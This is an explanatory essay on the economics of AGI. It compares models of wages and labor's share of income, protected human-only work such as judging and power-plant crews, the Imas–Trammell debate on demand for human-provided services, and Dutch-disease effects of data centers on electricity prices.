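Suppose AI systems produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. Compute would keep expanding the energy supply while the number of delivery workers stayed the same, so each extra delivery would become more valuable. Eventually an extra delivery would be worth more than the compute needed to make it, and firms would move some compute into deliveries. Restrepo proves this happens to every bottleneck. Some supplementary work may stay with people, because it may never become valuable enough to justify the compute.

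This is compatible with the principle of comparative advantage, even though that principle says trading partners gain from specializing in what they do relatively well. Both partners don't have to specialize. If one is large enough, it produces some of everything and its costs set the prices, as AI's do in Restrepo's economy.

If all work is a bottleneck, total output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + sum of CEU(s) × H(s) over all skills s).

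Here Q is total compute, A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), their compute equivalent, is the compute needed to replace one of them at the most compute-intensive work they can do. Before AGI, more machines usually made each worker more productive. But in this formula people and compute add up, so a worker adds A × CEU(s) to output, and earns that as a wage, however much compute there is. People who do supplementary work that firms leave to them earn less, since firms would otherwise automate it.

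Labor's share of income therefore can't exceed human compute divided by total compute:

labor share ≤ (sum of CEU(s) × H(s)) / (Q + sum of CEU(s) × H(s)).

Suppose 10 units of compute could replace one worker, and each unit adds $5,000 of output a year. Each worker therefore earns $50,000 a year. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute, labor and compute each receive half of all income. If the economy has 99,000 units instead, the workers still earn $50,000 each, but their share of income is 1 percent.

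For the real economy, Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, so eight billion people together perform between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. He puts the capacity of all computers at 10^21, although American AI chips alone come to about 10^22 in Korinek and McKelvey's count for 2025. The ceiling on labor's share is still above 99 percent, so it doesn't limit wages today. It would fall to 1 percent in about 10 to 17 years if computing capacity tripled every year from 10^22, or in about 33 to 53 years if capacity doubled every two years.

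These dates are very rough, because the number of operations in a brain is a poor guide to α. An AI system may need far more or far less computation than a person to do the same job. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the estimate, since any fixed amount of human compute becomes a negligible share of total compute if the total grows without limit.

### Can compute replace the human touch?

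Many people would want a human therapist even if an AI system gave equally good advice. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He doubts that patients would still insist on a person if an AI therapist matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and was available at any time. In his model, the human touch makes α high but still finite. If it raises α from 10 to 1,000, therapists can earn up to 100 times as much, but their share of income still tends to zero.

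Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, that this doesn't work for athletes. Sports fans value human struggle and achievement, which no amount of compute can supply, so α, the compute needed to replace the work, is infinite. But they also show, with an example, that output in the model can still grow without limit if any one kind of work does, while the price of all other work stays bounded. Athletes could keep their jobs while their share of income shrinks toward zero. They would keep their share only if people's demand for human performance was strong enough as incomes rose.

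Thompson and colleagues object more broadly to how Restrepo models demand. He assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles its total value to consumers. But as incomes rise, people shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education, and they may stop wanting more of some goods. Some people also value work itself as a way to learn or create, and full automation would take that away.

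They also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. If chips stop improving, more computing requires proportionally more spending. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, higher spending already accounted for most of the growth in American AI compute in 2025. If total compute stopped growing, labor's share would settle above zero. But if AI-run factories could keep building more chips and power plants, slower progress in chip design would only delay Restrepo's result. Scarce materials such as rare earths could be a more lasting limit.

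*Some Simple Economics of AGI* instead raises the possibility that people will remain essential for checking AI's work. The cost of automating a task falls as compute grows, but the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time and experience. If only people can do this checking, Restrepo's ceiling on wages doesn't apply to it. But his definition of AGI rules out checking that only people can do, because it gives checking, like any other work, a finite α. The dispute is therefore about whether AI systems will become good enough to check each other, which can't be determined from either model.

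Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages than about labor's share. He argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI, because some of them could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce as before. A protected sector would resemble one. But Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Thompson and colleagues add that his starting point is an economy with no automation, so the result doesn't show that workers would be better off than they are today.

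### Jobs that people reserve for themselves

When the law reserves a job for people, α is effectively infinite, because no amount of compute may replace the worker. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) introduced the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people. The effect on wages is clearest in the model from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024).

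Their model divides all production into small tasks. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is below 1, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages both grow about 2 percent. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year in the 20-year scenario, but wages collapse in both before automation is complete. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated. Nottingham associates nostalgic jobs with this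 last scenario, but Korinek and Suh model them in a separate extension.

Wages can collapse early because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Labor stays scarce only if

fraction of tasks that only people do > L / (K + L),

where L is the number of workers and K is capital, measured by the number of workers it could replace. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so people need exclusive hold of at least 18 percent of tasks. Below that, some workers must compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. With 99 units of capital per worker, 1 percent of tasks would be enough. A society would therefore need many nostalgic jobs at first and fewer as machines accumulated.

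This condition assumes that all workers are interchangeable. But judges need qualifications that most people don't have, so they could remain well paid while other wages collapsed. Protecting a few professions might then help their members a lot but do almost nothing for everyone else.

Korinek and Suh also calculate how quickly a government should let automation proceed if it wants wages to grow as fast as possible. The table applies their formulas to the parameter values from their simulations.

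| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Over 18% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, but labor's share still slowly drifts to zero. To keep it at 57 percent, the society would have to accept growth of 2 percent a year instead of 18. (For rates between 9 and 18 percent, Korinek and Suh's proposition has the labor share rising to one. This appears to be a slip, because wages in that range grow more slowly than output.)

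In their simulation of the wage-maximizing policy, the government begins to hold automation back in year 14. The society gives up little output at first, but eventually almost 100 percent of what it could have had, because output growth approaches 18 percent only gradually.

That policy slows automation without reserving any particular job forever. If people instead kept 5 percent of tasks permanently, then with the same parameters output would level off at roughly 45 times its starting level, and about half of it would go to labor. An economy growing 18 percent a year would pass that level in a little over 20 years and keep growing.

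### Cheap protection or a lasting share

Korinek and Suh's result relies on treating a judge's tasks as bottlenecks, because every task is essential when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. But Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary. Neither paper compares the two cases, but combining their models suggests a trade-off for any society that wants to protect human work.

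If the work reserved for humans is supplementary, its amount and price can stay bounded while the economy grows. Society then gives up little output by protecting the sector, but the sector's share of income tends to zero. If the work is a bottleneck, the sector's share may hold up, but reserving the work for humans limits the rest of the economy. The output people give up can then keep growing, and so can the pressure to lift the protection.

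A simple calculation shows how closely the two are linked. Suppose the work that a law reserves for people earns 5 percent of all income when the law takes effect, and the amount of that work never changes. Compute does all other work and then grows a millionfold. Without the law, compute could also have done the reserved work at the wage people earned when the law took effect.

| σ between reserved and other work | Price of reserved work, in units of output (start = 1) | Its share of income (start = 5%) | Output forgone |
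|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | about 500,000 | 5% | 47% |
| 1.25 | about 52,000 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 2 | 950 | 0.005% | 5% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1 | almost 0% | 0% |

At σ = 0.5, the reserved workers receive nearly everything, but output has grown only 20-fold instead of almost a millionfold. With perfect substitutes, the law does not reduce output, and the workers earn what they did before, which is now a negligible share of the total.

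"Output forgone" overstates the loss if people value human work for its own sake. Replacing a human concert with a robot one might add to measured output without making the audience any better off. But consumers who value human performance would choose the human concert even without a law protecting it.

### Courts

Restrepo's classification fits criminal courts well. The number of murder trials depends mainly on the size of the population, not on the number of robots or data centers. If AI-run output grew 100-fold while the population stayed the same, human judges could still hear every murder case. Reserving these trials for them would hardly slow the economy, even if each trial took as long as it does today.

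Commercial courts are different, because more business can mean more disputes. Suppose these courts employ one worker in 500 and their caseload grows in step with output. If only human judges could settle disputes and output grew 100-fold, the courts would need one worker in five. If the government didn't hire that many, firms would wait longer for rulings, and some might avoid deals they couldn't enforce. Judges would then be a bottleneck, and firms would have good reason to demand AI arbitration.

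Allowing AI arbitration would remove that pressure and is probably the cheapest way to preserve human courts, but judges would keep only the supplementary part of their work.

Reserving work for humans may be hard to defend even if it costs the economy almost nothing. Korinek and Juelfs point out that AI judges could eventually make more accurate and humane decisions than human judges, with less bias and random variation. A defendant facing prison might then demand an AI judge. Korinek and Juelfs also note that nostalgic jobs depend on people being able to tell humans from machines and having enough income to pay for human services. The law can help people tell the difference by licensing human providers, but it can't by itself create the income.

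### Electricity supply

Restrepo lists energy production as a bottleneck, so reserving it for people should give workers a more lasting share. Suppose the law requires human crews to run every power plant and make all operating decisions. Suppose also that better tools let the existing crews run up to 10 times today's capacity, and that more efficient machines need only a twentieth as much electricity per unit of output. The economy could then grow 200-fold before it ran short of crews, which would take about 20 years at 30 percent a year.

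During those years, the crews wouldn't be scarce, so the reservation would give them little extra bargaining power over pay. Their share of income would probably fall. Once the limit was reached, electricity would become very expensive and the crews could earn a great deal. But every AI-run firm would be paying those higher prices, and would lobby for repeal, build generators that the law didn't cover, or move to countries without the rule.

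Essential work doesn't always pay well. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one person to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Human labor is indispensable, yet wages could fall below the cost of survival because a second worker adds almost nothing. A law that required only a human signature to start up a power plant would have much the same effect. Power workers could keep their pay high by limiting the number of licenses, but that would give opponents another cost to point to.

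A society might still accept these costs in return for the power that comes from being indispensable, but it would have to keep accepting them as the gap between actual and possible output widened. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at every task as data accumulate, until capital is cheaper than labor for almost all tasks and labor's share of income cannot stay above zero. A law could reserve some of those tasks for people, but the savings from repealing it would grow as machines improved.

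### Do intermediate cases escape the trade-off?

Some work falls between these extremes. At σ = 1.25 or σ = 2 in the table, the price of reserved work rises without limit as compute grows, so it is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, but its share of income tends to zero. The forgone output approaches a limit of about 19 percent at σ = 1.25 and 5 percent at σ = 2. Workers in such a sector could become very rich without causing ever-larger losses for everyone else, but they would lose nearly all of their relative weight in the economy.

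*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same split for labor as a whole. More AI lowers labor's share of income whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only if σ is above a higher threshold. In the paper's main example, labor starts with 53 percent of income, and more AI raises wages while reducing that share.

A sector with σ = 1 might seem to offer the best compromise, because it keeps a constant share while output continues to grow. But in the 5 percent example, the forgone output rises from 7 percent after compute has grown tenfold to 47 percent after it has grown a millionfold, and it eventually approaches 100 percent. The reason follows from a standard growth formula for competitive economies with constant returns to scale:

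output growth = *s* × growth of reserved work + (1 − *s*) × growth of compute,

where *s* is the reserved sector's share of income. If the amount of reserved work is fixed and its share stays at 5 percent, output grows only 95 percent as fast as compute. Without the reservation, output would grow as fast as compute in the long run, so the gap widens forever. This holds for any production function of this kind, including ones in which σ changes over time. A fixed amount of human work can't permanently keep a positive share of income unless the forgone output also grows toward 100 percent.

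Under the formula, reserved work can avoid holding the economy back only if its own output grows. Courts could do this if better tools let the same number of judges resolve twice as many cases every time compute doubled. But after compute had grown a thousandfold, a judge who used to spend ten hours on a case would have only 36 seconds for each one, so AI systems would in practice be making the decisions.

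## Will people spend more on human-provided services as they grow richer?

Society loses little by keeping work human if customers would have chosen a person anyway. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), argues that customers will often prefer a person, and more so as they grow richer. He expects spending to move toward a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, such as care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and crafts.

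If AI cuts the price of food, clothes and software, people can buy more with the same income, so they are in effect richer. Richer people shift their spending toward goods with an income elasticity above 1, meaning goods for which demand grows faster than income. If these goods are mostly relational, the relational sector's share of spending rises. Baumol's cost disease adds to the increase, because automating a relational service would destroy part of its appeal, so these services become more expensive relative to automated goods. Imas puts more weight on income than on prices, since Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute most past structural change (over 75 percent, by his account) to rising incomes.

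Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks labor's share of national income may well shrink but will remain substantial. He also says the argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift.

### What richer households buy

In the US government's 2022 survey of household spending, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. Imas reports that the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If the richest fifth spent eight times as much on some service, it would take up nearly twice as large a share of their budgets as it does of the poorest fifth's.

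This pattern shows that richer people buy more of these services, but not that they buy them for the human contact. Restaurants and schools employ people today because machines can't yet do most of the work, whether or not customers want a human to serve or teach them. The survey is also a poor guide to nursing and teaching, since governments and insurers pay much of the cost.

Coffee is a better test, because machines have been able to make it for years. Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its work and cut staff, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. However, the company also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so its experience doesn't show how much customers valued the baristas themselves.

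### Do people value AI-made goods less?

Imas explains the appeal of relational goods partly by people's desire to have what others can't. Because this desire depends on comparison with others, more wealth doesn't quickly satisfy it. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024) found that people would pay more for a good when more people were barred from acquiring it. In auctions, randomly excluding some people from bidding raised the bids of those who remained and increased expected revenue more than adding bidders did. Participants were anonymous, according to Imas, so they weren't paying to show off.

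In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid for art prints described as human-made or AI-made. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but that of an AI-made print by only 21 percent. Imas interprets this to mean that people see anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist. In a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which is a stronger claim than the percentages in his essay support.

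*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) also found that competition from AI can help human artists. People saw more creative value in a work labeled human-made when comparing it with works labeled AI-made than with other human-made works. But the study measured how people judged art, which may not predict how much of their income they would spend on it.

Exclusivity can explain high prices for a few original prints, but it is a weak basis for employing millions of nurses and teachers. Patients would usually value a nurse's attention just as much if every other patient had it too. Public courts and schools would gain even less from exclusivity, because they are supposed to be open to everyone. Imas's broader claim about care and teaching depends on people wanting warmth, trust and attention from another person, which the art experiments don't measure directly.

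### How human work could receive nearly all spending

Philip Trammell, the economist who wrote Forethought's essay on labor as a luxury, shows that even a mild preference for human work could be enough to give it a very large share. He considers human-intrinsic goods, such as a concert by human players, which count as what they are only if a person provides them. Suppose people's satisfaction is

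u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work can provide at most 1, so people could live very well without any human services.

As in the CES model, relative prices depend on how much one more unit of each good would add. That amount is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. If L stays at 1, the value of another unit of human work stays at about 0.37 as K grows.

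| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Price of human work relative to machine-made goods | Human work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.27 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 810 | 99% |

When K, the quantity of machine-made goods, doubles from 5 to 10, the value of another unit falls by more than 99 percent, so people spend far less on these goods relative to human work. As K grows further, the share of spending that goes to human work approaches 100 percent. The same happens with any formula that limits how much satisfaction machine-made goods can provide.

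At K = 10, 99 percent of spending goes to human work, but people get only about 6 percent of their satisfaction from it. So a high share of spending wouldn't mean that people depended on each other's work for most of what they enjoyed.

In this model, human work is also a luxury. If K is 5 and L is 1 for each person, someone with less than 38 percent of the average income buys no human services, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on them. So the human-run share could depend heavily on a rich minority.

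### Other goods can stay scarce too

Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero in the long run. Human work gains its share in the model because it is the only thing that stays scarce. In reality, other things might stay scarce too, such as natural resources, unspoiled beaches, historical artifacts, flight paths for private jets, patented products and inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. Military equipment and other goods that people use to compete with each other could also keep their value even as they become more plentiful.

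Neither human performances nor any of these goods dominates the economy today. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and that the sector's wages come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Mining makes up slightly more of GDP than the whole arts sector, at 1.2 percent.

Some people may also always want more machine-made goods. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would always have a use for more computers. So would someone who wanted to live for thousands of years or explore space. Such people have more reason to save than those who soon run out of things to buy. If the savers start with half of all wealth, and their wealth grows 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows 3 percent, they will own 87 percent after a century. Most spending will then follow the savers' preferences.

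Patel thinks this is already visible among the very rich. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth is in Meta, which builds data centers. Imas replied that returns on investment would fall if people had enough machine-made goods, and that lower returns would encourage the rich to spend more on themselves. He added that past industrial magnates often built libraries and wanted their communities' admiration. Trammell answered that great fortunes have usually broken up because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them, but that much longer lives could change this.

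Investment limits the share of spending that can go to human-provided services, even if no one saves an extreme amount. If machines build all new machines and a third of all spending goes to building them, that share can't exceed two-thirds, however much people prefer human-provided services.

### Enjoying human services takes time

Most human-intrinsic services take up the customer's time as well as the provider's. Watching a play means not doing something else for an evening. Trammell represents this by changing the formula to

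u(K, L) = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^(−K)) + L,

where L is now the fraction of people's time that they spend on human-provided experiences, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. When machine-made goods are plentiful, all of one's time is worth about N if spent on them and 1 if spent with human providers. If N is above 1, people choose no human services at all, even free ones.

This makes the shift too abrupt, because every hour in the formula is alike and everyone has the same tastes. Real people would probably still want some variety. But Trammell gives examples of the underlying mechanism. People spend much more on films than on live theater, though a theater ticket often costs more. Many passengers prefer a self-driving Waymo to an Uber with a human driver, and he expects nearly everyone to do so eventually. Appetite and space at home are limited, much as time is, so a dinner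 cooked by a person replaces another dinner, and a handmade chair replaces another chair.

The argument is less convincing for services that save the customer time, such as childcare. A human nanny frees a parent's evening, although a robot nanny would too. Some human work also takes very little of the customer's time. A musician may spend years writing a song that lasts a few minutes. A person might add a single stitch to a sweater, but Trammell doubts that many customers would value that.

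Concentrated wealth is a bigger problem for the relational sector because rich people have limited time. If 1 percent of people received all the income from AI and everyone else worked for them, each rich person would have to employ 99 others. One employer could hardly give attention to that many people, so most of the workers would need to do something the employer valued but wasn't present for.

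### New goods keep appearing

Trammell's most important objection to his own model is that it holds the range of machine-made goods fixed. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want and then spend the rest of their income on singers. Output has since grown enormously, but singers' share of spending has stayed negligible, largely because people invented cars, phones and other goods that no number of horses could replace.

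He also gives the example of Coca-Cola, which can limit its own supply, an advantage that workers as a group don't have. Yet Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent, because rivals introduced new drinks instead of making more of the old ones.

To include new goods, Trammell lets N in the following formula rise over time:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

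Here N is the most satisfaction that all existing machine-made goods could provide. If N and K are both 10 and L is 1, human work receives 9 percent of spending, as in the first row of the earlier table. If K then increases tenfold, human work's share depends on how much new inventions have raised N.

| N after K has grown from 10 to 100 | Human work's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 10 (no new goods) | 99% |
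| 20 | 35% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

New goods would only have to triple the limit on satisfaction to cancel out a tenfold increase in quantity. But the pace would have to pick up, because if K grew a thousandfold, N would have to rise about 126-fold to keep human work's share at 9 percent. It is an open question whether AI can invent worthwhile new goods that quickly, and Trammell's historical examples can't show whether it will.

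Inventing new goods could also take up a growing share of income. American spending on research and development has risen from less than 1 percent of GDP before 1950 to 3.5 percent. If AI did this work, the money would go to the computers' owners. People may also invent new kinds of human performance, but Trammell expects fewer of these than of new goods, because human abilities limit what people can perform.

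Patel gives a possible early sign that new uses for computing power are keeping up with supply. An H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though the world has far more computing power and better chips. This would fit Trammell's view, but a temporary chip shortage could also raise rental prices.

### Performers or the whole of care and teaching?

Imas thinks Trammell reaches a pessimistic conclusion partly because he uses performers as his main example. Performers are a tiny group, whereas education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, about three in ten workers. If these services keep their human element, the relational sector starts out large.

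Imas gave Patel the example of a doctor. AI might take over the insurance forms, the calls to drug companies and even the diagnosis, leaving the doctor only to explain the result and comfort the patient. If patients would pay more to have that conversation with a person, Imas would still count the job as relational. He expects human contact to become the main thing such workers sell.

The number of people working in these services is a poor measure of how much customers would pay for human contact alone. Health care and education make up about a quarter of American GDP, but much of that pays for drugs, buildings, administration and tasks that AI could take over. If only a fifth of the spending remained as payment for human contact, it would equal 5 percent of GDP. Trammell accepts that the relational share may have risen over time if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, though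 the share of performers has not. The broader definition weakens his historical argument but doesn't refute his point about new goods.

If AI made every medical decision, Imas's doctor would still have a job but no control over those decisions, like the judges who merely sign AI-drafted rulings.

### Do today's rich show how others will spend?

According to Imas, very rich people buy handmade clothes and art, eat food that people have prepared for them, and spend a lot of time seeking the attention of others. He takes this as evidence that ordinary people would do the same if they became equally rich.

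In a comment on the essay, Trammell objected that rich people have probably spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. Average incomes have risen enormously since then, but the share spent on performers is still close to zero. Someone who studied the household of a medieval English lord would have learned little about how an American with an income of $40,000 spends it today, because most of what that American buys didn't exist then. Studying today's billionaires could be just as misleading about how people will spend as they grow richer.

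Imas replied that today's rich can choose between handmade goods and cheap automated substitutes, while medieval lords could not. He argued that if people with access to every modern product still favor human services, new products don't simply eliminate that preference. He also attributed the decline of artisans to tight budgets. In his account, most households bought factory-made shirts because they were much cheaper, and might return to handmade goods once they could easily afford them. Trammell answered that the rich may favor human services only because nobody has yet invented something they would like better.

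The decline of domestic service gives Trammell some support. More than a million people worked as servants in British homes in 1911, but live-in servants had become rare by the 1960s, although households were much richer. Washing machines and convenience foods replaced part of their work. But servants also left for better-paid jobs, and households might have kept more servants if they could still have hired them cheaply. An AI-run economy might offer fewer of those better-paid jobs.

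### Hubmer's race between preferences and technology

Both economists cite Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), which studies recent changes in labor's share of American income. According to Trammell, Hubmer divides consumption into 362 goods and measures how much labor and capital go into supplying each, including through its supply chain. Richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, so rising incomes should have raised labor's share. Capital goods also became cheaper relative to consumer goods, which could have helped labor too. But technology made production more capital-intensive, and this outweighed both effects.

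Imas concludes that demand can move toward labor-intensive services even while labor's total share falls. Trammell emphasizes that the effect of technology outweighed this shift in demand. He suspects that much of the change within Hubmer's 362 categories came from new products replacing old ones, although Hubmer doesn't describe it that way. Imas's and Trammell's readings are compatible, since Imas predicts only that labor will keep a substantial share. Hubmer's study can't show whether it will, because a decline over a few decades doesn't reveal where the share will settle.

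The study has two other limits as evidence about human-provided services. Labor-intensive goods take a lot of human work to make, but customers don't necessarily prefer that a person make them. Economists also disagree about whether labor's share fell. Imas told Patel that research by Atkinson, using the same accounting rules throughout, finds no decline.

### What evidence would separate the two views?

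Imas wants researchers to compare how much people would pay for a fully automated service with how much they would pay if a person did one particular task. For a medical visit, these comparisons might show that patients value having a person talk with them but not having a person read their scan. Repeating this for many services would give a much better estimate of the relational sector's size than employment figures do. Researchers would also need to vary prices and incomes, since a patient who would pay $20 extra today might pay $200, or nothing, when much richer.

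Such a survey can't cover products that nobody has invented, and those products are the main point in dispute. It would have to be repeated over many years, comparing households with the same real income. Trammell's prediction would look stronger if these households spent a smaller fraction of their income on human tutors, carers and restaurants with each new generation of AI products, and Imas's would if the fraction held steady or rose. Surveys of how people spend their time would also help, since Trammell expects people to turn down human services even when they can afford them.

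People may also get used to AI services. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution could counteract this, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find partners and have children. But any such effect would take many generations, far longer than the spending changes he and Trammell are trying to predict.

### Choosing a person and having no alternative

Even good evidence about consumer demand would apply only loosely to a sector that the law reserves for people. A ban on machines matters mainly when some customers would prefer the machine, so a growing market for human waiters is weak evidence about whether people would support reserving judging or teaching for humans.

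Parents who want human teachers can pay for a private school, but people can't individually buy human judges, and the two sides in a lawsuit may disagree about whether they want a human judge or a faster AI one. Trammell told Patel that human-only judging, juries and professional licensing strike him as "transitional", because political systems run by AI will probably out-compete the others once they are much more efficient. That is a guess about politics, and strong public attachment to human judges could prove it wrong. But people would have to express that attachment through votes and court budgets, because spending on concerts and restaurants wouldn't keep human judges in place.

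## Does an AI boom take resources from the human-run sector?

Human-run schools, courts and nursing homes need electricity, buildings, computers and staff, and a fast-growing AI-run sector would buy many of the same things. When one sector's growth squeezes others like this, economists call it Dutch disease, after the Netherlands, where manufacturing struggled in the 1970s while natural gas exports boomed. The standard explanation comes from *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982).

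### How a boom squeezes other sectors

Corden and Neary's model economy produces energy, manufactured goods and services. World markets set the prices of energy and manufactured goods. Services such as haircuts can't be traded abroad, so their price depends on supply and demand at home. In the simplest version, workers can change sectors but capital can't. Energy technology then improves, so each energy worker produces more.

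Energy firms respond by offering higher wages, which draws people out of both manufacturing and services. Corden and Neary call this the resource movement effect. The boom also has a spending effect, because it makes the country richer and people spend some of their new income on services. The price of services rises, so service employers can afford to pay more too. Manufacturers have to match the higher wages but can't raise their prices, because customers would buy imports instead. Both effects therefore leave manufacturing smaller than it would have been without the boom.

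Services lose workers to the energy sector but gain customers, so their output can rise or fall. It would rise if energy production used no labor, and fall if people spent none of their extra income on services.

In the model, the demand for services changes as follows:

growth in demand = η × income growth − ε × price growth,

where η and ε measure how strongly demand responds to income and price, as in the formula for food. Income growth equals the booming sector's share of national income multiplied by its productivity gain. If a sector with 5 percent of national income becomes 20 percent more productive, national income rises 1 percent. With η at 1.2 and ε at 0.5, people want 1.2 percent more services at the old price. If the number of providers can't grow, the price has to rise 2.4 percent.

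Corden and Neary also found several exceptions. If capital can move between all three sectors as freely as labor, manufacturing may even grow. If foreigners own the booming sector, the spending effect is weaker because some of the profits leave the country. If the new technology saves enough labor, the booming sector hires fewer people than before, and other sectors can recruit more easily.

### Where a protected sector belongs

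Care, teaching and judging are mostly non-traded services, since a patient, for example, needs a nurse nearby. A protected factory or human-run farm is in a much worse position, because it has to compete with AI-produced imports while paying more for its inputs. A tariff high enough to keep those imports out would make either one more like a non-traded service, since its prices would then depend on buyers at home.

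Unlike hairdressers, courts and public schools don't set their own prices, so new income reaches them only if a government raises their budgets. A country with data centers but no AI companies of its own could face higher electricity prices while most of the profits went abroad.

AI also uses an unusual mix of inputs. Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI's American labor costs in 2025 at about $11.3 billion, which is less than 0.1 percent of what the country's employers pay their workers. AI companies therefore hardly compete with schools for workers in general. They compete for electricity, chips, building sites and a few kinds of specialist.

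### What happened in oil and gas booms

Dutch unemployment rose from 1.1 percent in 1970 to 5.1 percent in 1977, as gas exports pushed up the guilder and made other exports more expensive. This is weak evidence for the theory, because manufacturing was also losing jobs in European countries that had no gas.

A more convincing 2016 study by Torfinn Harding and Anthony Venables compared 41 countries that export natural resources. It found that an extra dollar of resource exports reduced other exports by about 74 cents and raised imports by about 23 cents. Also in 2016, Hilde Bjørnland and Leif Anders Thorsrud found that oil booms in Norway raised productivity in the rest of the economy, though non-traded industries grew faster than traded ones.

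In a 2018 study of American counties, Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston found that oil and gas booms raised local wages, as the theory predicts, but that manufacturing grew instead of shrinking. Many factories supplied the drillers or sold to local customers who had more to spend. Only the factories that sold mainly to distant customers shrank, and their productivity did not fall. A county can attract workers from the rest of the country more easily than a nation can from abroad, so these results probably understate how much a national boom would hurt manufacturing.

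By analogy, firms that sell to the AI-run sector, such as makers of electrical transformers, should do well. A court or nursing home has little to sell to a data center, so it would gain only if its customers or the taxpayers who fund it had more money.

### Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

The best evidence so far comes from electricity prices, though researchers disagree about whether data centers raise or lower them. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centers lowered American household rates between 2015 and 2024, with a 10 percent increase in a state's data-center capacity reducing its residential price by about 0.4 percent. All three work or have worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund.

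Electricity bills can fall when a data center adds demand because they cover the fixed cost of power lines and plants as well as fuel. Suppose a utility sells 100 units of electricity at an average cost of 15 cents each, and a data center buys 10 more. If the extra units cost 10 cents each to supply, the average drops to about 14.5 cents. If they cost 20 cents each because the utility has run out of spare capacity, the average rises to about 15.5 cents. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their result in this way.

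By contrast, the data in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices* (Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci, 2026) show that ten more data centers in a utility's territory raise electricity prices by 13 percent, and a single very large one by 4 percent. Households pay more of the increase than businesses do. A Georgia Tech working paper found a result in between, with a small average rise in county rates after the first data centers arrived, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3.

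The two main studies may partly be measuring different things. Scalera and colleagues focus on the AI boom and on local utilities, whereas Watten and colleagues average over whole states and include years with plenty of spare capacity. Because companies may build data centers where power is cheap, both studies use older infrastructure to predict where data centers would go. Scalera and colleagues use fiber-optic cables, and Watten and colleagues use highways planned in 1947, which they acknowledge are only a weak predictor. Both sets of estimates depend on the debatable assumption that this infrastructure affects electricity prices only through data centers.

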